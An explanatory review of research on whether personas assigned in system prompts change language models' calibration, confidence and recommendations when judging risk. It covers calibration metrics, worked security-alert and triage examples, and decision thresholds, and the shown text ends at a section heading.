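# Do assigned personas distort a language model's calibration when it judges risk and severity?

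## What a persona is, what calibration is, and what an adviser reports

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting it piece by piece. Companies that build products on one often begin by assigning it an identity, called a persona or role, sometimes in a single sentence such as "You are an emergency physician" or "You are a cautious security analyst". Many of these products give advice about risk. A hospital might ask a model how urgently a patient needs care, a bank might ask how a client should invest, and a security team might ask whether an alarm is real. The patient's symptoms are the same whichever persona the model is given. If the model's probabilities, severity grades or advice change with the persona, one of the answers may be wrong. Whether it is depends on which output changed and what would count as an error in that kind of output.

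### The persona and the system prompt

The persona usually sits in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, which the model reads before the user's message. Google's *Use system instructions to steer the behavior of a model* compares these instructions to a "preamble". They also take priority over what the user writes. OpenAI's guide for developers compares the developer's message to a function in a computer program and the user's message to the function's arguments. The guide also lists what a developer's message generally contains, starting with "Identity".

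Estimates of how many prompts assign a role differ widely. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, collected 1,309 system prompts from products ranging from ChatGPT and Claude to single-purpose chatbots, such as a German teacher for beginners, and found "AI Role & Identity" to be one of seven recurring topics. Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026), in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, cite that analysis when they report that over 90% of prompts contain role or identity instructions. Mao, He and Chen (2025), in *From Prompts to Templates*, found a figure of only 28.4%, but they studied 2,163 prompt templates from open-source applications, in a collection that ends in January 2024. These templates are texts with blanks, often written for one narrow job, such as turning a document into structured data, that probably has less need of an identity. Where a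 role did appear, it usually opened the template.

The persona is a small part of a typical system prompt. Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, sorted the text of 407 system prompts, most of them leaked, by function. About 58% of the words concerned tools and procedures, and 2.9% concerned identity or persona. These shares are rough, since the automatic classifier matched the reference label on only 35 of 48 test passages. Still, a real product's persona tends to be surrounded by much more text, so the effect of changing one sentence in an otherwise short prompt may not be the same size in such a product.

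Developers assign roles to models because the companies that make the models recommend it. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers its current Claude models, says that a role focuses the model's behaviour and tone, and that "even a single sentence makes a difference". An older Anthropic guide also promised "enhanced accuracy" in work such as legal analysis. The evidence that roles improve accuracy is weak. Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the Wharton business school, reports a study in which Savir Basil and colleagues put roughly 500 very hard questions to six models. Expert roles did not consistently improve accuracy, though they did affect tone and presentation.

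A role could leave accuracy on exam questions unchanged and still affect judgments of risk. In an example from the older Anthropic guide, a user asks for the risks in a software contract, and Claude calls the agreement "standard" in the sample reply. In a second version, the user tells Claude that it is the General Counsel of a large technology company, and Claude finds several critical issues and advises against signing. This is a demonstration, not an experiment, and it can't show how much of the alarm came from the role. The second request also mentions that the software will run the company's core data infrastructure, and it asks for a professional opinion. The replies also describe different contract terms. In one, the customer keeps ownership of its modifications, while in the other the vendor gains joint ownership.

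A clean comparison changes only the role, so any remaining difference is the role effect. Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) did this for medical models in *The Persona Paradox*. They added one sentence to the system prompt, "You are a" followed by the persona, and kept the task, the patient's details and the text-generation settings fixed. For comparison, they ran the same cases with no persona and with the persona "Helpful Assistant".

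A model given no persona still has a character, the assistant that companies train into it before any developer writes a system prompt. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) instructed three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) to play 275 characters. They recorded the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it writes, and looked for the main direction along which the characters differed. The models' ordinary assistant lay close to one end, near roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant, while bards and ghosts lay near the other. A "no persona" condition therefore tests the default assistant, which may have its own leanings about risk, so it cannot be treated as a neutral baseline. Lu and colleagues also found that models given an occupation close to the assistant, such as lawyer, typically took on the work while still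 identifying themselves as an AI. For professional roles, the persona instruction seems to modify the assistant more than replace it.

The effect may also fade. In 30-turn conversations with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, Sampedro Mazon and colleagues found that the models expressed a prompted role less and less. Most tests of risk judgment score a single reply, so they measure the role's effect before it has had time to fade.

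### The model, the user and the person in the file

Research on "personas" covers the identities of the model, the user and anyone described in the case being judged. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, separates role-playing, where the persona belongs to the model, from personalization, where it belongs to the user. "You are a nurse" assigns the model a role, "I am a nurse" tells it about the user, and a case might describe a patient who is a nurse. Abdullahi and colleagues note that earlier clinical work had mostly used personas to vary the patient or to simulate clinicians working together.

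These identities differ in what information they can give the model about the case. A patient's age or occupation can be medical evidence, and a good adviser should consider it. It is harder to decide whether the user's identity should count. Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) call descriptions of the user "inquiry personas" in *Who's Asking?* and argue that they may properly affect the wording and difficulty of an answer but not its factual content. For that reason, they tested only questions with one verifiable answer. But in a risk assessment, the user may well disclose something relevant, such as having seen the patient collapse.

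From here on, we discuss only the role assigned to the model, which doesn't describe the patient or the user. At most, the role hints at the setting, because an emergency physician normally sees sicker people than a family doctor does, and a model might treat the role as a clue to where the patient is. Otherwise it contains no evidence about the case, so a change in the model's estimate needs an explanation.

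### One alert, four outputs

Suppose a company's security software raises an alert after an accountant's account logs in at 3:12 a.m. from a country where the company has no staff and downloads four gigabytes of files. An intruder may have stolen the password, or the accountant may be working to a deadline while on holiday. The company passes the alert to a language model that has been assigned a role in its system prompt. The model can report four different things about the alert.

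| Output | Example | What it can be compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the alert is malicious | 30% | The share of malicious alerts among those given 30% |
| Confidence in the verdict | "Benign", 70% sure | The share of correct verdicts among those given 70% |
| Severity if the alert is malicious | "High", on a scale from low to critical | The written rules of the scale, expert graders and, for some real intrusions, the damage |
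| Recommended action | Phone the accountant before locking the account | The company's costs and priorities |

The probability of an intrusion and the model's confidence in its verdict are easy to confuse, but they can move in opposite directions. A consistent adviser that gives an alert a 30% chance of being malicious is 70% confident that it is benign. If a persona lowers the probability to 5%, confidence rises to 95%. If the persona instead raises the probability to 95%, the verdict changes to malicious, and confidence again rises to 95%. A report that a persona makes a model "more confident" therefore doesn't show whether the model's estimate of the danger went up or down.

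Severity is a conditional judgment of how bad the intrusion would be if there were one, so it can be high even when the probability is tiny. The action depends on both the probability and the severity, and on how much harm each mistake would do. A 30% chance of an intruder may justify locking an account that can send payments, but not one that can only read the canteen menu. Two sensible advisers with identical estimates can still recommend different actions because they set different decision thresholds, the probability above which they would act.

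We can check the probability and the confidence against outcomes if somebody investigates the alerts and determines what they were. The check needs many alerts. A single intrusion does not refute a 30% estimate, since about three in ten alerts with that estimate should be intrusions. Investigators also need to examine benign-looking alerts as closely as alarming ones, or they will miss intrusions among the alerts that the model gave low probabilities.

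Outcomes are much less useful for checking judgments of severity. When an alert is a false alarm, or the team stops a real attack early, researchers can only guess how much damage an attack would have done. They mostly have to compare the model's grade with a written standard or with experts' grades.

We cannot judge the recommendation by its outcome alone. The company may lock the account, learn that the accountant was on holiday, and still have acted sensibly. To call the advice wrong, we have to know how much the company minds an interrupted holiday compared with a stolen set of accounts. So when a role changes only the recommended action, the change is not in itself a calibration error, though it may be wrong in other ways.

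### Two ways to read a model's confidence

Researchers can ask a model for a number expressing its confidence, or they can compute one from the probabilities the model uses to produce text. If the model writes "I am 70% sure", that is its stated confidence, also called verbalized confidence. The computed number is the token probability. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The token probability of an answer is the probability the model gives to the words in that answer.

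When a model chooses between fixed labels, its confidence in each one is that label's probability divided by the total probability of all the labels. If the model assigns 0.24 to "malicious" and 0.56 to "benign", with the remaining 0.20 spread over words that are not valid verdicts, dividing each label's probability by their sum, 0.80, gives 0.30 and 0.70. Abdullahi and colleagues used essentially this method to measure calibration over the labels for home care, routine care and emergency care. For longer answers, *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, so that a long answer does not score low merely because of its length.

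A model's stated confidence and its token probability can differ, and the token probability depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang tested five open models (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-8B) on four sets of questions. They kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changed only the text that came before the answer when they measured its token probability. The average probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, this change reversed which of the two measures was better calibrated.

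Kim and Kang did not vary personas, but a persona is also text placed before the answer. Their result therefore suggests caution about any study that adds a persona and observes a change in token probability, because part of that change might appear with any added sentence, even one that assigns no role. Stated confidence has the practical advantage that users see it. A role could change either stated confidence or token probability without a matching change in the other.

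### Calibration and its measures

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the thing turns out true. Of all the alerts that a calibrated adviser puts at 20%, about 20% prove malicious. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the cases into groups, or bins, with similar probabilities, takes the gap between the average probability and the actual frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

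$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\bar p_b-\bar y_b\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of cases, $B$ the number of bins and $n_b$ the number of cases in bin $b$. The average probability in the bin is $\bar p_b$, and $\bar y_b$ is the share of its cases that proved malicious. The same formula assesses confidence in verdicts if $\bar p_b$ is the average confidence and $\bar y_b$ the share of correct verdicts. Kim and Kang use this form, with ten bins of equal width. Zero is the best possible score. The result depends somewhat on how the bins are drawn.

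The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between each probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, where $y_i$ is 1 for a malicious alert and 0 for a benign one:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

A lower score is better. An adviser who gives a 90% probability to an alert that turns out to be malicious adds 0.01 to the sum, and one who gives 10% adds 0.81.

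AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the probabilities rank the alerts. It is the chance that a randomly chosen malicious alert received a higher probability than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Halving every probability would leave AUROC unchanged, because the alerts would stay in the same order. Some papers use AUROC to rank verdicts instead of alerts, such as Kim and Kang's, where it is the chance that a correct answer received more confidence than a wrong one.

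### Two hundred alerts

An invented example shows how these measures can differ. A company has 200 alerts, of which 60 are malicious. Under one role, the "flat role", the model gives every alert a 30% probability of being malicious. Under another, the "sorting role", it gives 10% to 150 alerts, of which 15 are malicious, and 90% to the other 50, of which 45 are malicious.

Both roles are perfectly calibrated, since 30% of the alerts rated at 30% are malicious, as are 10% of those rated at 10% and 90% of those rated at 90%. The average probability is also 30% under both roles. A study that compared only ECE and average risk would therefore find no role effect, even though the roles disagree on every alert, by 20 percentage points on 150 of them and by 60 points on the rest.

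If the security team has time to investigate 50 alerts, the sorting role leads them to 45 of the 60 intrusions. The flat role gives them no reason to pick one alert over another, and 50 chosen at random would contain about 15 intrusions. Both roles can be calibrated because calibration constrains only the averages of groups. In the sorting role, the model uses details that separate the alerts, such as the country of the login, while in the flat role it always reports the base rate, which is the overall share of malicious alerts.

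Given a wary role, the model in this example keeps the same two groups and the 90% estimate but raises the 10% estimate to 30%.

| Role | Probabilities given | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 30% for all 200 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Sorting | 10% for 150, 90% for 50 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| Wary | 30% for 150, 90% for 50 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.86 |

A little algebra explains the Brier column. In a group of alerts that all receive the probability $p$, and of which a share $f$ is malicious, the mean squared error is

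$$(p-f)^2+f(1-f)$$

The term $(p-f)^2$ is the penalty for poor calibration. The term $f(1-f)$ is the uncertainty left inside the group, and it shrinks as $f$ approaches 0 or 1. The flat and sorting roles both have a calibration penalty of zero. The flat role leaves all the uncertainty in place, $0.3\times0.7=0.21$, while the sorting role leaves only $0.1\times0.9=0.09$ in each group. The wary role adds a penalty of 0.04 on the 150 alerts whose danger it overstates, which brings its average to 0.12.

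Only the wary role is miscalibrated by ECE. But its Brier score is much better than the flat role's, and its AUROC equals the sorting role's because it ranks the alerts in the same order. Its error on the 150 alerts can be described either as overstating the risk of intrusion or as underconfidence in its verdict of "benign", which it gives with 70% confidence and which is right 90% of the time.

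## Whether a role changes stated confidence and forecasts

A role can distort calibration by changing the model's confidence, its accuracy or both. If an expert role raised a model's confidence and accuracy by ten percentage points each, the gap between them would stay the same, but if it raised only confidence, the gap would grow. So we need to know how roles affect accuracy before we can interpret a change in confidence.

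### Accuracy under an expert role

In *Playing Pretend* (2025), the Wharton study mentioned earlier, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues used 198 PhD-level science questions from the GPQA Diamond test and 300 questions on engineering, law and chemistry from the MMLU-Pro test. They asked each question 25 times per prompt on each of six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some prompts told the model it was a world-class expert in a named field. Others told it that it was a layperson, a young child, or a toddler who thinks the moon is made of cheese.

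On GPQA Diamond, no expert role reliably raised any model's accuracy, even when the expertise matched the question. The only significant gain came from the young child role, which raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 9.8 percentage points. One chance result is unsurprising among dozens of pairings of role and model. On MMLU-Pro, expert roles helped Gemini 2.0 Flash (the engineer role added 8.9 points), but none significantly helped the other five models, and nine comparisons showed significant losses. Roles with little knowledge were more likely to lower accuracy. For example, the layperson, young child and toddler roles all lowered o4-mini's score on GPQA Diamond.

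Basil and colleagues found that a role could dramatically change performance on an individual question, in either direction, while barely changing the overall score. Researchers therefore have to compare the confidence a model states under a role with the answers it gives under that same role. Refusals also make roles harder to compare. When Gemini 2.5 Flash played an expert in the wrong field, it declined to answer in about 10.6 of 25 attempts per question, typically because it supposedly lacked the expertise. If researchers leave the refusals out, they compare roles on different sets of questions.

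Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found larger losses in small open models. They used MMLU, an older test of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. In their main comparison, accuracy was 71.6% with no persona, 68.0% with a minimal one such as "You are a mathematician", and 66.3% with a description of about 150 tokens. The damage varied enormously between models:

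| Model | Default prompt | Empty system prompt | Average over 12 personas | Expert matched to the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 71.3% | 66.9% | 69.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 64.0% | 49.1% | 46.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | not tested | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 51.0% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 51.5% | 35.1% | 34.4% |

Much of this loss probably has little to do with expertise. Llama-3.1-8B lost 4.4 points when the researchers emptied its system prompt, and it did slightly worse with a matched expert than with the average persona. Under a persona that described it as a highly capable and helpful assistant, its social science score fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Such a prompt doesn't remove the model's knowledge of social science, so the scoring method is a likelier cause.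 Hu and colleagues counted whichever of the letters A to D had the highest token probability as the model's choice, instead of having it write an answer. Text placed before an answer can shift those probabilities for reasons unrelated to knowledge.

Small models may also be less stable. In *Persona Non Grata* (2026), changing the persona affected multiple-choice accuracy more in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters than in one with 8 billion, and less in Qwen models. In the larger models that Basil and colleagues tested, an expert role usually changed average accuracy little, so if such a role makes a model more confident, the added confidence is mostly not matched by greater accuracy.

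### Asking for confidence without the answer

In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested whether roles make models more confident. They put physics, chemistry and biology questions to Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o, all released in the first half of 2024. The high-school and college questions came from MMLU, and the expert questions came from GPQA, which includes GPQA Diamond.

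Models that answer a question and rate their confidence in the same reply usually report 80% to 100% confidence, however hard the question is. Xu and colleagues suspected that producing an answer interferes with judging it, so they separated the two tasks. In one prompt, the model answers ten multiple-choice questions, giving only the option letters. In another, it reads the same questions and estimates how many it can answer correctly, without answering any. The model's confidence is this estimate divided by ten, and its accuracy is the share of its answers to the first prompt that are correct. They call this method answer-free confidence estimation, or AFCE.

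On expert chemistry questions, GPT-4o expected to get 69.4% right when it answered and estimated in one prompt, and it got 38.9%. With AFCE it expected 51.1% and got 37.8%. It was still overconfident, but much less so. Averaged over the nine combinations of subject and level, AFCE reduced the expected calibration error of the ordinary method from 27.0 to 14.5 points for Llama, from 33.2 to 13.8 for Claude and from 23.2 to 13.2 for GPT-4o. (The paper credits GPT-4o with the largest cut, 58.4%, but its detailed results show that this figure belongs to Claude. Two sets of averages seem to have changed places.)

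AFCE also lowers confidence on easy questions, which can make calibration worse. Llama got 90% of the college biology questions right under either method, but its calibration error rose from 1.4 points to 17.1 with AFCE. The method also gives only one confidence estimate for every ten questions, so it can show that a model is overconfident overall, but not whether the model is less confident in the answers that are more likely to be wrong.

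### Experts, laymen and randomly chosen people

For the persona tests, Xu and colleagues used AFCE with an expert in the subject, a layman and a "randomly chosen person". They measured how the overconfidence under each role differed from the model's ordinary overconfidence about itself:

$$(\text{confidence}_{\text{role}}-\text{accuracy}_{\text{role}})-(\text{confidence}_{\text{self}}-\text{accuracy}_{\text{self}})$$

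When accuracy is the same in both cases, it cancels out, and the score is the difference in confidence. If a model predicts 6 correct answers out of 10 for itself and 8 for an expert, and gets 5 right either way, the expert's score is +0.2.

All three models gave clearly positive scores for the expert and negative ones for the layman. Llama and GPT-4o also gave negative scores for the randomly chosen person, while Claude treated this person much like itself. Accuracy stayed roughly constant across the roles. Xu and colleagues chart these effects without printing the values, so their direction is better established than their size.

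They also assigned demographic identities, telling the model that it was, for example, a middle-aged Asian woman. Llama and Claude were underconfident under every such identity, and more so as women than as men or non-binary people. Both were less confident as adults under 25 or over 54 than as adults aged 25 to 54. GPT-4o's confidence hardly varied. The paper contradicts itself on race, describing the Asian persona as more confident than the others in its introduction but as among the most underconfident in its results.

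### How the same shift helps or hurts

If a role changes a model's confidence but not its accuracy, calibration can get better or worse, depending on how its original confidence compared with its accuracy. Suppose a model states 70% confidence on every question with no role, 90% as an expert and 40% as a layman, and gives the same answers in all three cases. Each case then has a single confidence bin, so its expected calibration error is the absolute difference between the stated confidence and the share of correct answers.

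| Role | Stated confidence | ECE on hard questions (35% right) | ECE on medium questions (60% right) | ECE on easy questions (90% right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layman | 40% | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| None | 70% | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Expert | 90% | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0 |

The model is best calibrated in the layman role on hard questions, with no role on medium ones, and in the expert role on easy ones, although its knowledge is the same in all three conditions. A researcher who tested only hard questions would conclude that modest roles improve calibration, and one who tested only easy questions would conclude that they worsen it. The AUROC is 0.5 in every cell, as it was for the flat role in the earlier example.

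Real models spread their confidence over several bins, but a similar rule holds. With $\bar p$ for average confidence and $\bar y$ for overall accuracy,

$$\mathrm{ECE}\ \ge\ |\bar p-\bar y|$$

Expected calibration error (ECE) equals the gap between average confidence and accuracy when the errors in all the bins point the same way. In *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (2026), language models with randomly assigned roles judged whether statements were true. They were right 64% of the time, with an average confidence of 83%. The ECE was 0.19, the same as the gap, so the models were overconfident at practically every level of confidence. For such a model, a role that adds five points of confidence everywhere without changing accuracy raises the ECE by 0.05, and one that removes five points lowers it by 0.05, as long as every bin remains overconfident. Neither change would show that the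 model had become better or worse at judging its own answers.

### Whose score is the model predicting?

The comparison of experts and laymen has a problem. To measure accuracy, Xu and colleagues told the model "You are a" layman and had it answer the questions. But in the prompt they print for measuring confidence, they describe a person called A as a layman in the subject and ask how many questions A can answer correctly. A model could respond sensibly to both prompts and still appear badly calibrated, because its estimate of a layman's score is compared with its own score.

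The stereotype that experts do far better than laymen is accurate for people. Basil and colleagues note that people with PhDs in the relevant fields score 65% on GPQA Diamond, while skilled non-experts with unrestricted web access score 34%. A model's estimate based on this stereotype becomes an error only if we treat it as a prediction of the model's own performance, which the role barely changes.

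The demographic prompts are closer to an ordinary system prompt, since they assign the model an identity and have it estimate how many questions "you" can answer. But "you" could still mean either the language model or the character, and a reasonable answer for one may be wrong for the other.

More specific wording would remove most of the ambiguity. Suppose the system prompt assigns the role of a layman and the user then asks one of these questions:

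| Question to the model | What to compare the reply with |
|---|---|
| How many of these ten questions would a typical layman get right? | Scores of real laymen |
| How many of these ten questions can you answer correctly? | Unclear: the layman's score or the model's |
| How many of these ten questions will this language model get right while it plays a layman? | The model's score under the role |
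| How likely is the answer above to be correct? | The share of such answers that are correct |

The last wording is about a piece of text instead of a person. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses a prompt of this kind, showing the model a question with its earlier answer and asking how likely "the answer above" is to be correct. To isolate the role's effect, a researcher could show the model the same ten answers twice, once in the role of an expert and once in the role of a layman. If seven are right, the correct estimate is seven both times. Any systematic difference would be an effect of the role on confidence, not a forecast of how many questions a layman can answer.

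This test lacks the separation that defines AFCE, because the model must see an answer before rating it. The third wording in the table keeps the separation, though it may be an odd question to ask a model. The model might also keep answering as the character despite the wording, so the researcher would also need to ask the direct question about laymen and check whether the two estimates differ.

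The request for confidence has to be worded the same way for every role, because its wording can affect the result. In *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), rephrasing the request for an answer left stated confidence nearly unchanged, with a stability score of 0.986 (higher is steadier). Rephrasing the request for confidence lowered the score to 0.913. Xu and colleagues asked the model how many questions "you can answer" when it had no role and how many "you think A can answer" for the expert and the layman, so some of the measured difference could come from the phrasing. But phrasing alone can't easily explain why the expert scored high and the layman low, since those two prompts differ only in the role.

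### Personalities and confidence in a finished answer

In *Judging with Personality and Confidence*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked models to grade how well a passage answers a search query, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). Human graders had already marked the same passages, more than 15,000 in three collections. After each grade, the researchers reminded the model of the grade and asked how confident it was, from 0 to 100, that "this answer is correct".

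Psychologists often describe personality by five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry). For their roles, Chen and colleagues described one person very high and another very low in each trait, then compared these ten personalities with a prompt that had none. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B and DeepSeek-v3. They tested three of the models both with and without step-by-step instructions, which made 24 combinations of model, instructions and collection.

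In all 24 combinations, a role low in conscientiousness (disorganised and prone to leaving things until the last minute) lowered confidence in wrong answers and improved the overall score that Chen and colleagues used for confidence. High neuroticism did the same in most combinations, though not for DeepSeek-v3. High conscientiousness gave GPT-4o and both Llama models the most confidence in their correct answers, but also left them too confident in their wrong ones. A developer might describe an adviser as meticulous and reliable to get careful judgments, but for these models that description could increase overconfidence.

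The overall score is not a measure of calibration, however. Chen and colleagues calculated one minus the average confidence in wrong answers, $R_O$, and the average confidence in right answers, $R_U$. They then combined them in a harmonic mean:

$$\mathrm{HMR}=\frac{2R_OR_U}{R_O+R_U}$$

A judge that is right 80% of the time and always states 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated. Its $R_O$ is 0.2 and its $R_U$ is 0.8, so its HMR is 0.32. If a personality makes it state 50% every time, its ECE rises from 0 to 0.30, but its HMR improves to 0.50. HMR improves when confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, but it can also improve when a judge moves its confidence toward the middle of the scale.

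The untidy and anxious personalities made most of the models less confident when they were wrong. Whether this improved calibration depends on how overconfident the models had been. Chen and colleagues judged most of them to be overconfident, especially the larger ones, so calibration probably improved for the larger models. Improvement is less likely for Llama-3-8B, which tended to state too little confidence even when it was right. Agreement with the human graders was modest. For DeepSeek-v3 on one collection, Cohen's kappa was 0.275, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

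The descriptions also included instructions on how to talk. The neurotic personality was to make "self-critical or pessimistic remarks" and voice its insecurity, so a lower confidence number may simply reflect that instruction. This explanation fits the disorganised personality less well, because its description specifies a relaxed tone and doesn't mention doubting one's answers. Chen and colleagues suggest that the role makes the model less concerned with upholding the authority of its judgments, but they did not test this.

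Unlike the roles in Xu and colleagues' study, these personalities also changed accuracy. Low agreeableness, described as sceptical and blunt, brought every model's grades closer to the human graders'. On the collection above, it raised DeepSeek-v3's kappa from 0.275 to 0.308. Low agreeableness may help because models trained to please people grade generously, and a disagreeable role makes them stricter.

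### Forecasts of events

Advisers on risk often have to estimate something that has not happened yet, whereas science questions and relevance grades have known answers. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 prompts on 100 yes-or-no questions about events up to the end of December 2024, such as whether the company X would declare bankruptcy that year. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Their training data ended in July 2024 or earlier, so they could not have memorised the outcomes.

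The control prompt asked only for a probability. Another prompt began by telling the model it was "a highly accurate superforecaster, known for making well-calibrated predictions". Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The average forecast was 45.3% with both prompts, but individual forecasts were more spread out with the superforecaster role. They were 17.1 percentage points from 50% on average, compared with 13.4 for the control.

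Bolder forecasts are better only if they are bold in the right direction. The Brier score for one question, with forecast $p$ and outcome $y$, can be written as

$$(p-y)^2=\tfrac14+\left(p-\tfrac12\right)^2-2\left(p-\tfrac12\right)\left(y-\tfrac12\right)$$

The term $\tfrac14$ is the score for always saying 50%. The squared term is a penalty for moving away from 50%, whatever the outcome. The final term lowers the score when the forecast leans towards the actual outcome and raises it when the forecast leans away. We can use the published averages and standard deviations to estimate how much each prompt increased the squared term. This increase is how much the Brier score would have worsened if the extra spread had contained no information about the outcomes.

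| Prompt | Average distance from 50% | Expected change in Brier score if the extra spread were uninformative | Actual change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 13.4 points | – | – |
| Superforecaster role | 17.1 points | +0.013 | −0.001 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 17.2 points | +0.017 | −0.011 |
| Bayesian reasoning | 19.9 points | +0.027 | +0.030 |

The superforecaster role moved the model's forecasts further from 50%, and these shifts were in the right direction just often enough to keep the score from worsening. The Bayesian prompt, which told the model to start from a prior probability and update it with each piece of evidence, moved the forecasts even further from 50%. The score worsened by about as much as it would if the extra spread contained no information.

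Only the Bayesian change in the last column is statistically distinguishable from zero. A simpler analysis by Schoenegger and colleagues put the superforecaster's improvement at 0.006 instead of 0.001, which is still not distinguishable from zero. The role changed how decisive the forecasts were but had no detectable effect on their accuracy, so a user who saw 75% instead of 65% would have no reason to trust the number more.

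The superforecaster role may not have caused even the change in boldness. Asking the models to explain their reasoning step by step, with no role, had almost the same effect on the forecasts' distance from 50%. The control forecasts were also unusually close to 50%, and only two of the 38 prompts produced closer ones. The median distance was about 15 points, so most additions to the prompt made the forecasts somewhat bolder. The superforecaster role added 3.7 points compared with the control, but about 2 compared with the median prompt.

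Another possible explanation is the prompt's exact wording. After describing the superforecaster, the prompt continues "Then provide a probabilistic estimate", and "then" may lead the model to write some analysis first. The control doesn't include that word. Another prompt in the set, "Take a deep breath", has the same continuation without a role, and it produced an average distance of 14.6 points. If that is a fair comparison, the continuation accounts for about a third of the superforecaster's effect. The rest could come from the identity itself or from longer reasoning that results from it. To test this, a researcher could compare the lengths of the replies or require the model to answer every prompt with only a number.

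A prompt warning the models about overconfidence had less effect than the role. With the warning, the average distance was 13.7 points, practically the same as in the control. The models were already close to 50% on many questions, so there may have been little overconfidence to remove.

In a follow-up, Schoenegger and colleagues tried a much longer superforecaster prompt, with an explanation of the Brier score, an instruction to begin with base rates and a list of rules that good forecasters follow. They also added o1 and o1-mini, OpenAI models that reason at length before they reply. The long prompt improved the Brier score by 0.002, which is also indistinguishable from no effect.

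All of these forecasting models date from 2024. A superforecaster has no particular reason to lean towards yes or no, but a cautious security analyst does, because missing an attack is usually worse for the analyst than raising a false alarm. We therefore can't infer from the unchanged average of 45.3% whether a cautious role would raise estimates of danger.

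## When a role changes the recommended action: emergency triage

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. A model doing triage usually recommends an action, such as staying at home or going to an emergency department, without giving a probability. This makes the effect of a role harder to interpret than in forecasting. If a model sends more patients to hospital under one role, it may have raised its estimate of the danger, or kept the same estimate and lowered its threshold for sending them.

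### Where the threshold comes from

Suppose a patient has a probability $p$ of having a stroke, and an adviser must decide whether to send the patient to hospital. Sending someone who has no stroke costs $C_{FP}$ (FP stands for false positive), and keeping someone with a stroke at home costs $C_{FN}$ (false negative). If we count only the costs of mistakes, the expected cost of sending the patient is $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$ and the expected cost of not sending is $p\,C_{FN}$. Sending is better when

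$$p\,C_{FN}>(1-p)\,C_{FP},\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

The fraction on the right is the decision threshold. If a missed stroke is 19 times as harmful as a needless referral, the threshold is $1/(1+19)$, or 5%. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms.

A model can give opposite advice under two roles even when it estimates the same risk. Suppose that under both roles it gives each of 1,000 patients a 10% chance of a stroke, and 100 of them turn out to have one, so its estimates are perfectly calibrated. Under the first role it treats a missed stroke as 19 times as bad as a needless referral, and under the second as only three times as bad. If it minimizes expected harm, it will refer these patients only under the first role.

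| Cost of a missed stroke, in needless referrals | Threshold | Cost of sending all 1,000 | Cost of sending none | Advice at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 5% | 900 | 1,900 | Go to hospital |
| 3 | 25% | 900 | 300 | Do not go |

Each piece of advice is right given how it weighs the possible errors. Most doctors would reject the second weighting for a stroke, but they would be disagreeing with its values, not with the 10% estimate.

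Over-triage means assigning a patient more urgency than the case needs, and under-triage means assigning less. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* explains that under-triage can delay recognition of a life-threatening illness, while over-triage diverts scarce resources and can worsen crowding, which is itself associated with worse outcomes. A needless referral therefore does more harm when the department is full, and a sensible threshold for referral would be higher then.

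The reference answers in a triage test also depend on a threshold for how much risk warrants emergency care. A patient whose symptoms have already passed may need an emergency department if the town has no next-day stroke clinic, but only an appointment if it does. When a role lowers a model's triage accuracy, its answers match the reference labels less often, and the mismatch may come from a different estimate of the medical risk or from a different threshold.

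### One sentence and five medical models

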